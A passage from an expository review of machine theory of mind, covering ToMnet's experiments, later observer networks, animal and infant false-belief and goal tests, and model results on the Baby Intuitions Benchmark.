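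Whatever holds for all agents ends up in the network's weights. Whatever is particular to one agent has to go into two vectors, which ToMnet computes afresh each time. The character net f turns each past episode into a vector, and in most of the experiments ToMnet adds these up to get the character embedding:

e_char = f(episode 1) + f(episode 2) + …

The mental-state net g reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

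e_mental = g(current episode up to step t − 1, e_char)

The prediction net combines both vectors with the present state of the maze, x_t, and gives a probability for each of the five possible actions a (four directions and staying put):

π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

The sum in the first formula resembles the tally from the corridor, where each step added to the evidence. But the numbers in these vectors have no assigned meaning. The designers chose the names "character" and "mental state" for what they hoped the vectors would capture, and the basic training objective doesn't require them to capture either.

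From the second experiment on, ToMnet has three things to predict. One is the next action. Another is which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode. The third is the successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time, in which later steps count for less:

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ γᵏ I(the agent is on square s after k more steps), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, … to the end of the episode

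I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Z scales the map so that it adds up to 1. With γ = 0.5, if an agent will take two more steps, each to a new square, the map gives a weight of 0.57 to its present square, 0.29 to the next and 0.14 to the last. ToMnet predicts such maps for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Training gives the three kinds of error equal weight and adjusts all three nets together.

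All of these targets are behaviour, but the second, which object the agent will consume, is very like a goal label, because an agent that plans well will usually consume the object it likes best. This would be a serious objection to any claim that ToMnet found goals by itself if Rabinowitz and colleagues had not also trained a version on next actions alone.

ToMnet trained on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples, in every experiment but the first. In *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeat the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's criticism that an infant who learned to infer goals this way by the age of six months would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This criticism is about how ToMnet learns and doesn't settle what it has learned.

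### Agents that want nothing

The agents in the first experiment have no goals. Each chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of its position. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. An agent makes the same move almost every time when α = 0.01, and its moves are mixed when α = 3. For each α, the researchers drew 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet to predict an agent's first move in a new maze, given between zero and ten single moves by that agent.

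The best possible prediction has a simple formula. If the agent has made move a in n_a of N observations, then

P(next move is a) = (n_a + α) / (N + 5α)

After a single step left, the probability of a second step left is 0.96 for α = 0.01 but 0.25 for α = 3. ToMnet's predictions were close to the ideal ones, and each network did best on the kind of agent it had trained on. A network trained on a mixture of the two kinds learned to expect both.

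This formula uses only the counts of past moves, so they are the sufficient statistic for these agents. The two-dimensional character embedding sorted agents by the same counts. Agents that mostly went up lay in one direction from the centre, and agents that mostly went left lay in another. The architecture can therefore produce a tidy embedding that summarises habits without representing goals when habits are what distinguish the agents. This is a reason for caution about treating the tidy embeddings in the later experiments as representations of goals.

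In a small student-style project, *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) simplified ToMnet and trained it on 42 cars in a racing simulator. The network predicted a car's next movement from a stretch of throttle, brake and steering inputs and the resulting movements. Its error on 12 unseen cars was low (a mean squared error of 0.008, against 0.004 in training). When the pair plotted its embeddings, off-road vehicles formed a tight group, as did track cars, while sports cars were scattered. Very heavy cars also lay together, and the year of manufacture made no visible difference. The pair judged the embeddings only by eye, and all the cars drove on one track. Still, the network produced clusters that would look like personalities if the cars had been agents, even though cars have no desires.

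### Planners with private rewards

The agents in the second experiment have goals. Each maze contains four objects, and each agent has its own reward for each object. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these rewards so that one object had nearly all the value. An agent loses 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. Consuming any object ends the episode. The agents see the whole maze and compute the best route by value iteration, a method that calculates the value of each square from the rewards that can be reached from it.

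In one version, ToMnet was given only single moves, each from a different past maze, and had to predict the agent's behaviour in a new one. Its predictions improved as the number of past moves increased from zero to ten. It beat chance even with no past moves, because all agents share some behaviour, such as moving out of corners. In one example, walls shut the agent in a chamber with the blue object. Given evidence that this agent preferred pink, ToMnet still predicted that it would take the blue object. This was correct, because the agent would lose more by waiting than by taking the blue object.

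The researchers then plotted the two-dimensional character embeddings of 100 agents. The agents were grouped by preferred object, although ToMnet had never been trained to predict rewards, and agents it had not yet observed were in the middle. The groups also appeared when ToMnet learned to predict only the next action, so they did not depend on training it to predict which object an agent would consume, a target that is almost the goal itself.

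An agent's embedding stays the same across mazes and, combined with a new maze, yields the right move, including the way around walls. This meets most of the definition of a goal variable and is the best evidence for one in the 2018 work.

However, these agents differ almost only in their preferred object. Any two-number summary that improves the predictions will sort them by that object, just as the summary of the random agents sorted them by their favourite move. A tally of how often an agent approached each colour could produce the same plot. The tally alone doesn't explain the predictions, because the network also needs something like route-finding, as with the wall in the corridor, and the chamber shows that "it heads for pink" is too crude a rule. The two readings then differ mostly over whether one adjustable quantity controls the route. Rabinowitz and colleagues could have tested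 this by moving a pink-preferring agent's vector into the blue group and checking whether the predicted routes changed accordingly, but they report no such test for the planners.

One experiment in "Machine Theory of Mind" made the inference harder by raising the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. No object is worth more than 1, so two extra steps cancel any possible gain, and these agents generally go for the nearest object. ToMnet had to infer from a few episodes which sort of agent it was observing. After one episode in which an agent passed up closer objects to reach a distant orange one, it predicted that the agent would go for orange from any starting square. After an episode in which the agent took the nearest object, a green one, it predicted that the agent would usually take whatever was close.

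Counting consumed colours can't do this, since both agents had consumed one object each. The observer has to weigh the choice by what else was available, much as the repaired tally weighed steps by the layout. But a two-part rule would also work: "if it passed nearer objects, expect the same colour again; otherwise expect the nearest." The evidence here is a set of example mazes, with no accuracy figure over many mazes that might show where such a rule fails.

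### Trained agents and the information bottleneck

For the third experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the planners with neural networks that had learned to act by reinforcement learning. An agent now earned a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal, marked by a star, and another 1 for then consuming its preferred object. There were three species of agent. Blind agents could not see the maze and remembered only their previous actions and rewards. Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 × 5 squares around them and reacted to what they saw. Sighted agents with memory had both the window and the memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents (three species, four preferred objects and ten training runs of each combination) and tested it on 120 others from separate training runs.

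The researchers measured what each part of ToMnet contributes by leaving parts out and by shuffling, which gives the prediction net the embedding of another agent in the batch. The losses on the 120 new agents are below. Lower is better, and the columns are not comparable with one another.

| Embeddings available | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
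| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

The action loss was 0.72 for agents from the training set, almost the same as for new agents, so ToMnet did not simply memorise individuals. The character embedding accounts for nearly all the improvement in predicting which object an agent will consume, as one would expect if it held a lasting preference. Shuffling the embeddings among agents raises the action loss from 0.73 to 1.69, which is worse than the 1.61 from guessing equally among five actions. So the network relies on the embedding, and a wrong one leads it to wrong predictions. This crude intervention would be stronger evidence that the network represents goals if those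 predictions matched the agent the embedding came from, but the reported losses don't show whether they did.

To give these agents different preferences, the researchers took an agent that had learned to seek, say, blue and swapped two colours in its input, so that it behaved as if it preferred pink. They did not train a separate agent for each colour. One could describe the result as an agent that wants pink or as one that wants blue and mistakes pink for it. As with the perverse agent in the corridor, behaviour can't show which description is right.

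ToMnet trained poorly on this population when the character embedding had only two dimensions. With eight it predicted well, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found it hard to see any structure in the embeddings. The information was presumably there, since shuffling the embeddings did such damage, but plots did not reveal it. They suspected that the deep prediction net could work with a tangled code and that nothing in training favoured a simple one.

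They therefore added an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much the embedding may contain. The character net now outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution q over embeddings instead of a single vector, and the network pays a cost for every departure of q from a fixed standard distribution p:

cost = β × D_KL(q(e_char) ‖ p(e_char))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The weight β rose from 0 to 0.01 during training, and the mental-state embedding had a similar penalty. An embedding dimension that does not improve the predictions enough to offset its penalty reverts to the standard distribution and carries no information.

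With a penalty on information, four of the eight dimensions went unused, two separated the three species, and the other two separated the preferred objects. Training on prediction alone had already produced a usable code for the preferred object, and the penalty made that code easier to interpret. This fits the cautious version of the argument for goal variables, which holds that training finds them when they are the simplest solution, although here the researchers had to add the pressure towards simplicity themselves.

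A further result favours the behavioural reading. Blind agents were rewarded for a particular object just as the others were, but they couldn't see it and so couldn't act on the preference. ToMnet's embedding didn't encode which object they preferred, and the dimensions for it stayed at the standard distribution. The embedding therefore contains preferences only as far as they show in behaviour, though no observer could do better from behaviour alone.

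The other detail is harder to explain in terms of goals. Among the sighted agents without memory, the bottleneck revealed two clusters that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about. Comparing ToMnet's predictions for the two showed that one group explored mazes anticlockwise and the other clockwise, following the right-hand or left-hand wall. This is a habit, yet it appeared in the same vector and in the same way as the preferred object. The embedding seems to encode whatever varies in the population and helps prediction, with no special status for goals.

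### Objects that move while the agent isn't looking

The fourth experiment adapts the Sally-Anne test to a maze. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly trade places. An agent with a 5 × 5 window could see only two squares in each direction. If the swap happened beyond that, its next step did not change, and it headed for where its preferred object had been. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze. Because ToMnet could not report a belief, Rabinowitz and colleagues measured its predictions of where the agent would go, an idea they took from research on infants and apes.

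In a set of hand-built mazes, an agent passed the blue object it preferred, walked on to the subgoal and then had to turn back. The researchers compared the probability of turning back with and without a swap. A swap within two squares made the real agents much less likely to turn back, while a more distant one made no difference. ToMnet had trained on 40 agents, and its predictions for new ones followed this pattern. The researchers then let agents roam ordinary random mazes and, for each agent that had already seen its preferred object, compared its behaviour with and without a swap. ToMnet's predictions again changed more for near swaps than for far ones.

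On a mentalistic reading, ToMnet distinguishes what it can see from what the agent can see, and predicts the agent's actions from the latter. Alternatively, it may have learned a rule such as "agents ignore distant changes", which doesn't involve beliefs. The test in the random mazes measured how much a swap changed the predicted policy, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This doesn't show whether the prediction changed in the right way, so a network that was simply less sensitive to distant squares would do fairly well.

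This rule, in its simple form, faces two difficulties. The first comes from populations of agents with different fields of view, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 squares. Some of these agents can see a swap three squares away and others cannot. ToMnet's predictions reflected this difference, which it could have learned only from each agent's past behaviour. The rule would have to become "this agent ignores changes beyond a distance specific to it", which is close to a variable for what the agent can see.

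The second difficulty surprised Rabinowitz and colleagues. When they trained ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swaps, the curves were qualitatively the same. This network can't have learned how agents respond to swaps from examples of them doing so.

The result without swaps counts against a rule about changes but not against a rule about last sightings. An agent with a small window walks past its favourite object if it never comes close enough to see it, even in mazes without swaps. To predict such agents, ToMnet has to learn that an object affects an agent only after the agent has been near it. It may also learn that the agent then returns to where the object stood at that time. Together, these two regularities amount to the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, and they give the right prediction for a swap.

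The real agents' window has a sharp edge, but the effect ToMnet predicted from a swap faded gradually with distance and extended to swaps the agent could not have seen. This happened even when all the agents had the same 5 × 5 window, so uncertainty about which agent was which can't explain it. A network that represented the window as two squares each way should have produced a sharp edge. The curves look more like a learned influence that weakens with distance, although neural networks often blur sharp boundaries, and a smooth curve could conceal a rough estimate of the window.

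### Beliefs taken from the agents' own reports

In the last experiment, ToMnet learned from more than behaviour. As an extra task, the agents had learned to output, for every object, the probability that it was on each of the 121 squares and the probability that it was absent. Rabinowitz and colleagues treated these outputs as the agents' beliefs and trained ToMnet to predict them from behaviour. ToMnet attributed more false beliefs to agents with smaller windows, as it should have, and the soft boundary appeared again.

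The agents' reports are a side output of their memory and do not affect their actions. Predicting a report is therefore predicting one more output, and ToMnet could learn how reports correlate with trajectories without using that correlation to predict the agent's moves. The researchers also doubt that the method would scale, because it needs access to other agents' inner states during training.

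The embeddings from this experiment are more relevant to goals. With the bottleneck, two dimensions encoded the agent's field of view. Blind agents and those with 3 × 3 windows were easy to tell apart, while 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 overlapped, presumably because those agents behave so alike. Three other dimensions encoded the preferred object, with the four objects at the corners of a rough tetrahedron, the natural shape for four options with no order among them because its corners are equally far apart. Each preference occupied the same place whatever the agent's field of view. If ToMnet represents goals, one would expect it to encode preference separately, in a form that combines freely with other traits. But the researchers built their population by combining every window with every preference, and the most compact code for such a population keeps the two apart.

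### What later observers added

Several groups have since tried to improve on ToMnet. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, suspected that its character embedding has too little influence because it is just one more input to the prediction net. In their network, Trait-ToM, past behaviour instead sets some of the prediction net's weights, so each agent gets a slightly different predictor. They compared it with a retrained ToMnet of about the same size on agents that fetch a key and take it to a door of their favourite colour. When all kinds of agent were mixed in training, ToMnet correctly predicted the current intention (find, go to or pick up) of agents that search systematically 76% of the time, and Trait-ToM 82%. For the next action, the figures were about 60% and 61%.

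ToMnet did much worse when the kinds of agent came one after another. Its accuracy on the same intentions fell to 53% in one order and 47% in the other, against 56% and 55% for Trait-ToM. The good results of 2018 thus depended in part on a well-mixed population. Most of ToMnet's extra errors compared with Trait-ToM came when an agent changed direction. When the agent kept walking forward, both did equally well, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ToMnet relies heavily on the current trajectory. Much of its accuracy therefore seems to come from a behavioural rule that the agent will go on as it is going.

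The false-belief result carried over to the new setting. Across swaps at different distances, the size of the change ToMnet predicted correlated with the true change at 0.93 for agents with 3 × 3 windows and 0.85 for those with 9 × 9. Trait-ToM did slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.86. But the training data included swaps, so the experiment doesn't test the most surprising claim from 2018, that ToMnet doesn't need them in training. It also doesn't test whether a network would identify goals without being trained to, because both networks received the agents' preferences and intentions as training labels.

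ToMMY, by an overlapping team, addresses a different weakness. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue that compressing an agent's whole history into one vector loses details from long ago. ToMMY stores past moments and looks up those that resemble the present one. In a series of rooms, an agent collects a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and ignores the balls in the others. ToMMY identified the favourite colour better than ToMnet, including when it was trained with three rooms and tested with five. The gain came from keeping more of the agent's history, which is nearly the opposite of reducing it to a goal. ToMMY, too, learned from preference labels.

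ToMnet+ (2020), by Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues, extended the approach to social preferences, which it learns from how agents interact with social targets, according to Mao and colleagues. The observer can then predict more, but it is still a question whether a record of whom an agent tends to approach represents the agent's goal or only predicts its actions, as it is for a record of which colour the agent approaches.

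Many newer networks receive the mental states as training targets, which changes what their success can show. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a ToMnet-style module for teamwork on the partner's true intentions, which the game supplies. The similarly named networks in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) are small language models trained on written Sally-Anne stories, with the correct answers to questions about what one character believes. The models scored nearly 100% on these questions. On untrained questions about what one character thinks another believes, they scored 56% to 79%, where guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. But a model that ignored one of the two names and answered the simpler question would also be right whenever the two answers coincide,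 so it could beat chance too. And because the models learned from answers about beliefs, their results are not evidence that watching behaviour produces concepts of belief.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares networks trained with and without labels for mental states. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. One network predicts the destination from past and present routes without labels, roughly as ToMnet would. A second must base its prediction on two explicit sets of numbers, representing what the pedestrian likes and which places they believe are open, and is trained on the true values of both. When tested on combinations of false beliefs absent from training, with the whole route visible, the unlabelled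 network predicted the right destination 41% of the time and the structured one 52%. A third network, which was trained with the labels but could bypass the explicit numbers, got 44%. The data set was small (2,040 training episodes), but in this setting the unlabelled network evidently hadn't learned an equally good summary of the pedestrian.

Editing the explicit numbers also changes the network's predictions. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's inferred preferences with a hand-made preference for another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by 0.34 on average. The network detected false beliefs poorly, scoring 33% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Although the pedestrians did act on false beliefs, removing the belief part changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point, whereas accuracy fell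 substantially without the preferences.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) returns to training on prediction alone, as in the original ToMnet, but uses a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The researchers set two small random automata to respond to each other and trained the transformer on the joint sequence of their outputs. A linear probe then recovered, almost perfectly, the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each automaton's hidden state. The two sets of probabilities were in separate parts of the network's activations, with no added bottleneck. When the researchers replaced the part for one automaton with values from a different history, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those appropriate for the new values, though not every process they tried could be steered this way.

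An observer needs fewer dimensions to represent its beliefs if it tracks the agents separately. If each automaton has three hidden states and the second has three possible outputs, a joint belief needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 3 + 9 − 2 = 10. But the separation can fail if the observer sees only a coarser version of the behaviour.

This is much stronger evidence of internal structure than the 2018 plots, but the structure is a set of memory states, and the automata have no goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be written as two agents responding to each other, even if no interacting agents produced it. A network that keeps separate variables for each agent may therefore have found only a convenient way to divide up a sequence.

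## Tests taken from research on infants and animals

Chimpanzees and babies cannot tell researchers what they think another individual wants or knows, so researchers have to infer it from how they behave. For decades, researchers have argued over whether these subjects attribute mental states to others (mind reading) or only follow rules about others' visible behaviour (behaviour reading). ToMnet's success on a version of the Sally-Anne test raises the same question, and some of the experiments designed for animals and infants also suit neural networks.

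### Chimpanzees competing for food

Early experiments mostly tested what chimpanzees understand about people, and the results were mostly inconclusive. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees compete with each other instead (described in Aru and Vicente, 2018, *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*). A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee sat in cages facing each other, with two walls and some food between them. When both animals can get at a piece of food, the dominant almost always takes it. Subordinates got more food when only they could see one of the pieces, so they seemed to take into account what the dominant could see.

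In 2001 the same team varied what the dominant had seen earlier. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* reports that a subordinate that has watched someone hide food is more likely to approach the food later if the dominant did not see it being hidden. Subordinates also changed their behaviour when the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with one that hadn't, so they apparently kept track of which rival had seen what.

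Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that a rule about behaviour explains these results equally well. A chimpanzee that has competed for food for years could have learned that dominants go for food they are facing, or were facing earlier, with nothing in between. Adding "because they see it" to this rule changes none of its predictions. The objection is hard to answer because even an animal that does reason about seeing has to work out who sees what from the same cues, such as posture, orientation and barriers. Any experiment that provides those cues therefore also allows the animal to succeed by using the rule.

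In the 1990s Andrew Whiten had already suggested how behaviour reading might gradually become mind reading. Suppose a rival can find out where food is in four ways, and that this knowledge affects three things it might do (go there, guard the place, attack a thief). An animal that learns each connection separately needs 4 × 3 = 12 rules. An animal with an intervening variable, a single internal state such as "this rival knows", needs only seven links, four into the state and three out of it. A fifth way of finding out then requires one new link instead of three, and whatever the animal has learned about knowledgeable rivals applies immediately. The argument for a goal variable as a compact way to predict behaviour is similar. It also has the same difficulty as the tally in the corridor, because a sceptic can describe the intervening state as a category of past events ("has had a clear line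 to the food") that has nothing to do with minds.

### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that draws on the subject's own experience. A chimpanzee tries on two visors of different colours, one transparent and one opaque, though an onlooker can't tell which is which. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the visors, and can beg for food from either. If it begs more from the person in the transparent visor, it can't have learned this by watching people in visors, because it has never seen anyone else wear one. It must have applied to another individual what it learned from wearing the visors itself.

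An attempt with chimpanzees raised among people failed, but ravens did better in a related experiment. Ravens hide food and guard it against thieves. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens that had learned to look through a peephole guarded their food when the peephole was open and they could hear another raven, even though no rival was in sight. As a group, they did not account for the limited view from each peephole. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed a test of this kind.

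The strongest result with apes comes from an earlier false-belief test described in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017). Great apes watched a scene while researchers recorded where they looked in anticipation of what a person would do, and the apes' looks fitted the person's false belief. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes also took account of a person's belief when they helped that person. Both results could also be explained if the apes had learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

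In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues combined the looking test with the idea behind the goggles. Some apes became familiar with a new opaque barrier, and others with one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through from close up. All then watched a film in which someone moved an object while a second person was behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque expected the second person to search for the object in its old place. Since both groups saw the same film, a rule based only on that person's visible behaviour would have produced the same expectation in both.

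This excludes a whole family of rules, which is rare in this debate. A sceptic can still say that the apes learned something like "nobody can follow events from behind this barrier", with no notion of seeing. But that rule applies to both the ape itself and others, and the ape could use it to predict what they will do in a new situation, so it would serve most of the same functions as attributing sight to them.

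All of these experiments concern what the other individual sees or believes. They assume that it wants the food or the object, so they provide little evidence about whether animals represent goals.

### Trained agents in the feeding task

Aru and Vicente suggested giving the feeding task to agents that learn by reinforcement. Many tests for humans, including the Sally-Anne test, depend on language, whereas competing for food has an obvious reward. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version in a grid world, with a neural network controlling the subordinate. The subordinate receives 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see the food, loses 1,000 points if the dominant can, and loses 0.1 points for each step. Both agents see far, but only over the half of the grid in front of them. The researchers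 placed the food and the dominant at random within an area of 5 × 5 squares.

After 20 million training steps, the best version of the network took the food in 93% of cases where the dominant couldn't see it and avoided it in 99% of cases where the dominant could. This version received the scene and chose its moves relative to its own position and direction. Versions that used fixed compass directions for the scene, the moves or both learned the task less well.

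The subordinate behaves as if it understood what the dominant can see. But the grid has no walls or other obstacles to block the view, so a short formula gives the same answer. Let d be the dominant's square, f the square with the food, and u an arrow one square long in the direction the dominant faces. The dominant sees the food exactly when

(f − d) · u ≥ 0

The dot stands for the scalar product, and the condition means that the food isn't behind the dominant. If the dominant faces right, for instance, any food to its left is safe. In this world the formula is true exactly when the dominant can see the food, so the subordinate's behavior there can't show which of the two it has learned. With a wall, food could be in front of the dominant but hidden from it. Labash and colleagues note that the original experiments used obstacles and theirs did not.

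The dominant never moves, and the reward scheme imposes the 1,000-point loss regardless of what the dominant might want. One could replace the dominant with a lamp that lights half the grid, and apply the same loss to lit food, without changing the task mathematically. The subordinate therefore doesn't need to predict any behaviour or infer a goal.

Training was also long enough for at least 200,000 episodes, but there are only about 30,000 starting positions, and the final test used all of them. The network could therefore have encountered nearly every test case during training. Labash and colleagues call its skill "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that it learned through extensive training on one task to do what children and chimpanzees do without any training on it.

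They also trained linear probes to read from the networks' activations whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded in three of the four versions, but only one version played well, so at least two held the information in an accessible form without turning it into good play. The researchers suspect that these networks had difficulty converting the information into moves.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

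Infant research offers a test directly about goals. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left for the bear than if it reached right for the ball. The reach to the left was the more familiar movement, so the longer look suggests that they expected the hand to go for the ball. The swap in the corridor has the same logic.

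*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this and related experiments into short films that suit both infants and neural networks. The films show simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving about a grid, seen from above. In each episode, the observer watches eight films in which an agent behaves consistently, then a test film with either an expected or an unexpected outcome. The unexpected outcome was designed to look more like the earlier films, so an observer that relied on surface similarity would be more surprised by the expected one. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. A network's surprise is measured by its prediction error on the worst-predicted frame. The network scores a point if this error is larger for the unexpected film than for the expected one, so guessing gives 50%.

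Three of the six tasks concern goals. In the preference task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap positions. The unexpected outcome is that the agent goes to the old place, where the other object now is. In the multi-agent task, either the original agent or a new one goes to the object that the original agent had passed over. This should be surprising only when the original agent does it. In the inaccessible-goal task, the agent goes to the object it had passed over, either because barriers now enclose the one it prefers or for no visible reason.

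Two tasks are about efficient movement. In one, an agent has been going around an obstacle. After the obstacle disappears or changes, the agent either takes an efficient path or keeps making a detour. In the other, the agent made detours from the start with nothing in its way, so the observer should no longer expect it to move efficiently. In the last task, an agent has to fetch a key and open a lock to remove a green barrier around an object. When the barrier no longer blocks the way, the observer should expect the agent to go straight to the object without fetching the key.

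For *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed these films to 58 infants aged 11 months over video calls, in 288 sessions. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two of the six tasks: when an agent switched objects in the preference task (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). A smaller group had shown both effects in an earlier experiment, which makes the preference result more credible than its p-value alone would. In the multi-agent task the infants tended to look longer at the expected outcome, perhaps because it contained an unfamiliar shape. The other three tasks showed no reliable difference. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that a changed layout looked to the infants like a different place, and that a key and lock they had never handled meant little to them.

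### How the networks did

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks that use ToMnet's design, with the eight earlier films in place of past episodes. Two of them predict the agent's next movement, an approach called behavioural cloning. One of these encodes the earlier films with a simple feedforward network and the other with a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order. The third is also recurrent and predicts the whole next frame of the video. All three trained on 28,000 background episodes that combined the elements of the tests in other ways. For example, the networks were shown agents with consistent preferences, but only when both objects were right beside the agent.

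Two later models can be compared with these. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, trained a transformer on the same episodes to predict the agent's position and the next frame. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote a probabilistic model with goals built in. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model was more surprised by the unexpected film. The infants' column shows whether infants looked reliably longer at that film.

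| Task | Infants | Cloning, feedforward | Cloning, recurrent | Video, recurrent | Video transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Yes | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | No | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | No | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | Yes | 96.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Inefficient agent | No | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
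| Instrumental action | No | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

The preference task gives the best evidence on whether the networks represent goals. The feedforward network scored 26%, well below chance, so in about three quarters of the pairs it did not expect the agent to stay with the same object. It had learned to expect the agent at a particular place, although its training contained evidence that agents prefer particular objects. The two recurrent networks were at chance because they mostly expected the agent to go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The recurrent cloning network's failure may have begun in training, since it also did much worse than the feedforward network on the background episodes about preferences.

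Some of the better scores have simple explanations. Stojnić and colleagues point out that, in the inaccessible-goal task, a network needs to have learned only that agents move to objects and that barriers block them. Its prediction is confident when one object is within reach and split when two are, so the agent's choice differs less from the prediction in the first case. The network then scores a point without having detected any preference. In the key task, all three 2021 networks scored about 99% when the test film had no barrier but only 47% to 63% when the barrier's position determined whether the agent needed the key. They had apparently learned that agents go straight to the object.

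Stojnić and colleagues measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' across the six tasks, and found distances of 0.30 to 0.49. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised was closer to the infants, at 0.14. This counts strongly against the networks, but it also reflects how small the infants' own differences in surprise were. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect efficient movement even from an agent that has been inefficient. The evidence for this is weak, because the infants' difference in that task wasn't significant (p = 0.119) and the conclusion rests largely on the lack of a clear contrast with the efficient-agent task. The infants' surprise in the preference task is much better evidence that they have something the 2021 networks lack.

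The transformer did much better on preferences, with 82%. Hein and Diepold then removed small patches of the earlier films to see which ones mattered. In 53% of cases the most influential patch came from the last two frames of a film, when the agent was arriving at its object. The transformer also did almost as well with one earlier film as with eight. It may expect the agent to go to the object where the agent was last seen. Unlike "go to the same place", that rule still works after the swap, as would a rule such as "it heads for the blue object".

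The transformer scored 93% in the key task, but its errors are more informative than its score. In 47% of cases it predicted, at least in part, that the agent's first step would land on the key, which was usually far away but had always been right beside the agent in training. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the film when nobody had used the key, because the barrier had always gone by then in the training episodes. Hein and Diepold conclude that the transformer exploits quirks of its training data. They also found that linear probes could read the position of the goal object from its activations, but 18,000 of the 28,000 background episodes contain only one object, so in most of them a probe only had to locate that object.

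### A model with goals built in

The Bayesian model's scores are between 96% and 100%. It keeps two quantities for each agent, a set of probabilities θ for which object the agent will choose and a number β for how efficiently it moves. In each film the agent picks a goal according to θ, after the model has removed any objects it can't reach. It then moves according to

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

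Here Q(s, a) is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal from state s if the agent starts with action a. With β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it keeps more strictly to the shortest path. In an open corridor, stepping away from the goal makes the route two steps longer than stepping towards it, so the odds of stepping towards it are e^(2β) to 1. The corridor agents that followed their goals nine times out of ten would have β = 1.1.

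From the earlier films the model infers θ and β by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out treating two objects alike, with a weight of 1 for each. After eight trips to the same object, the probability that the agent will choose it again is

(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

This is a tally of past choices, with the same form as the formula for agents without goals in ToMnet's first experiment. Here, however, the model passes the chosen object to a route planner, which finds a path through the next layout. The model succeeds in the multi-agent task because it starts a new tally for each new agent.

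The model scores a test film by how much its probabilities for the goal and for the agent's efficiency shift during the film, and by how unlikely the observed movements are. It converts each of these three measures into a plausibility between 0 and 1, then multiplies the three to get the plausibility of the film. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned this last step on synthetic episodes.

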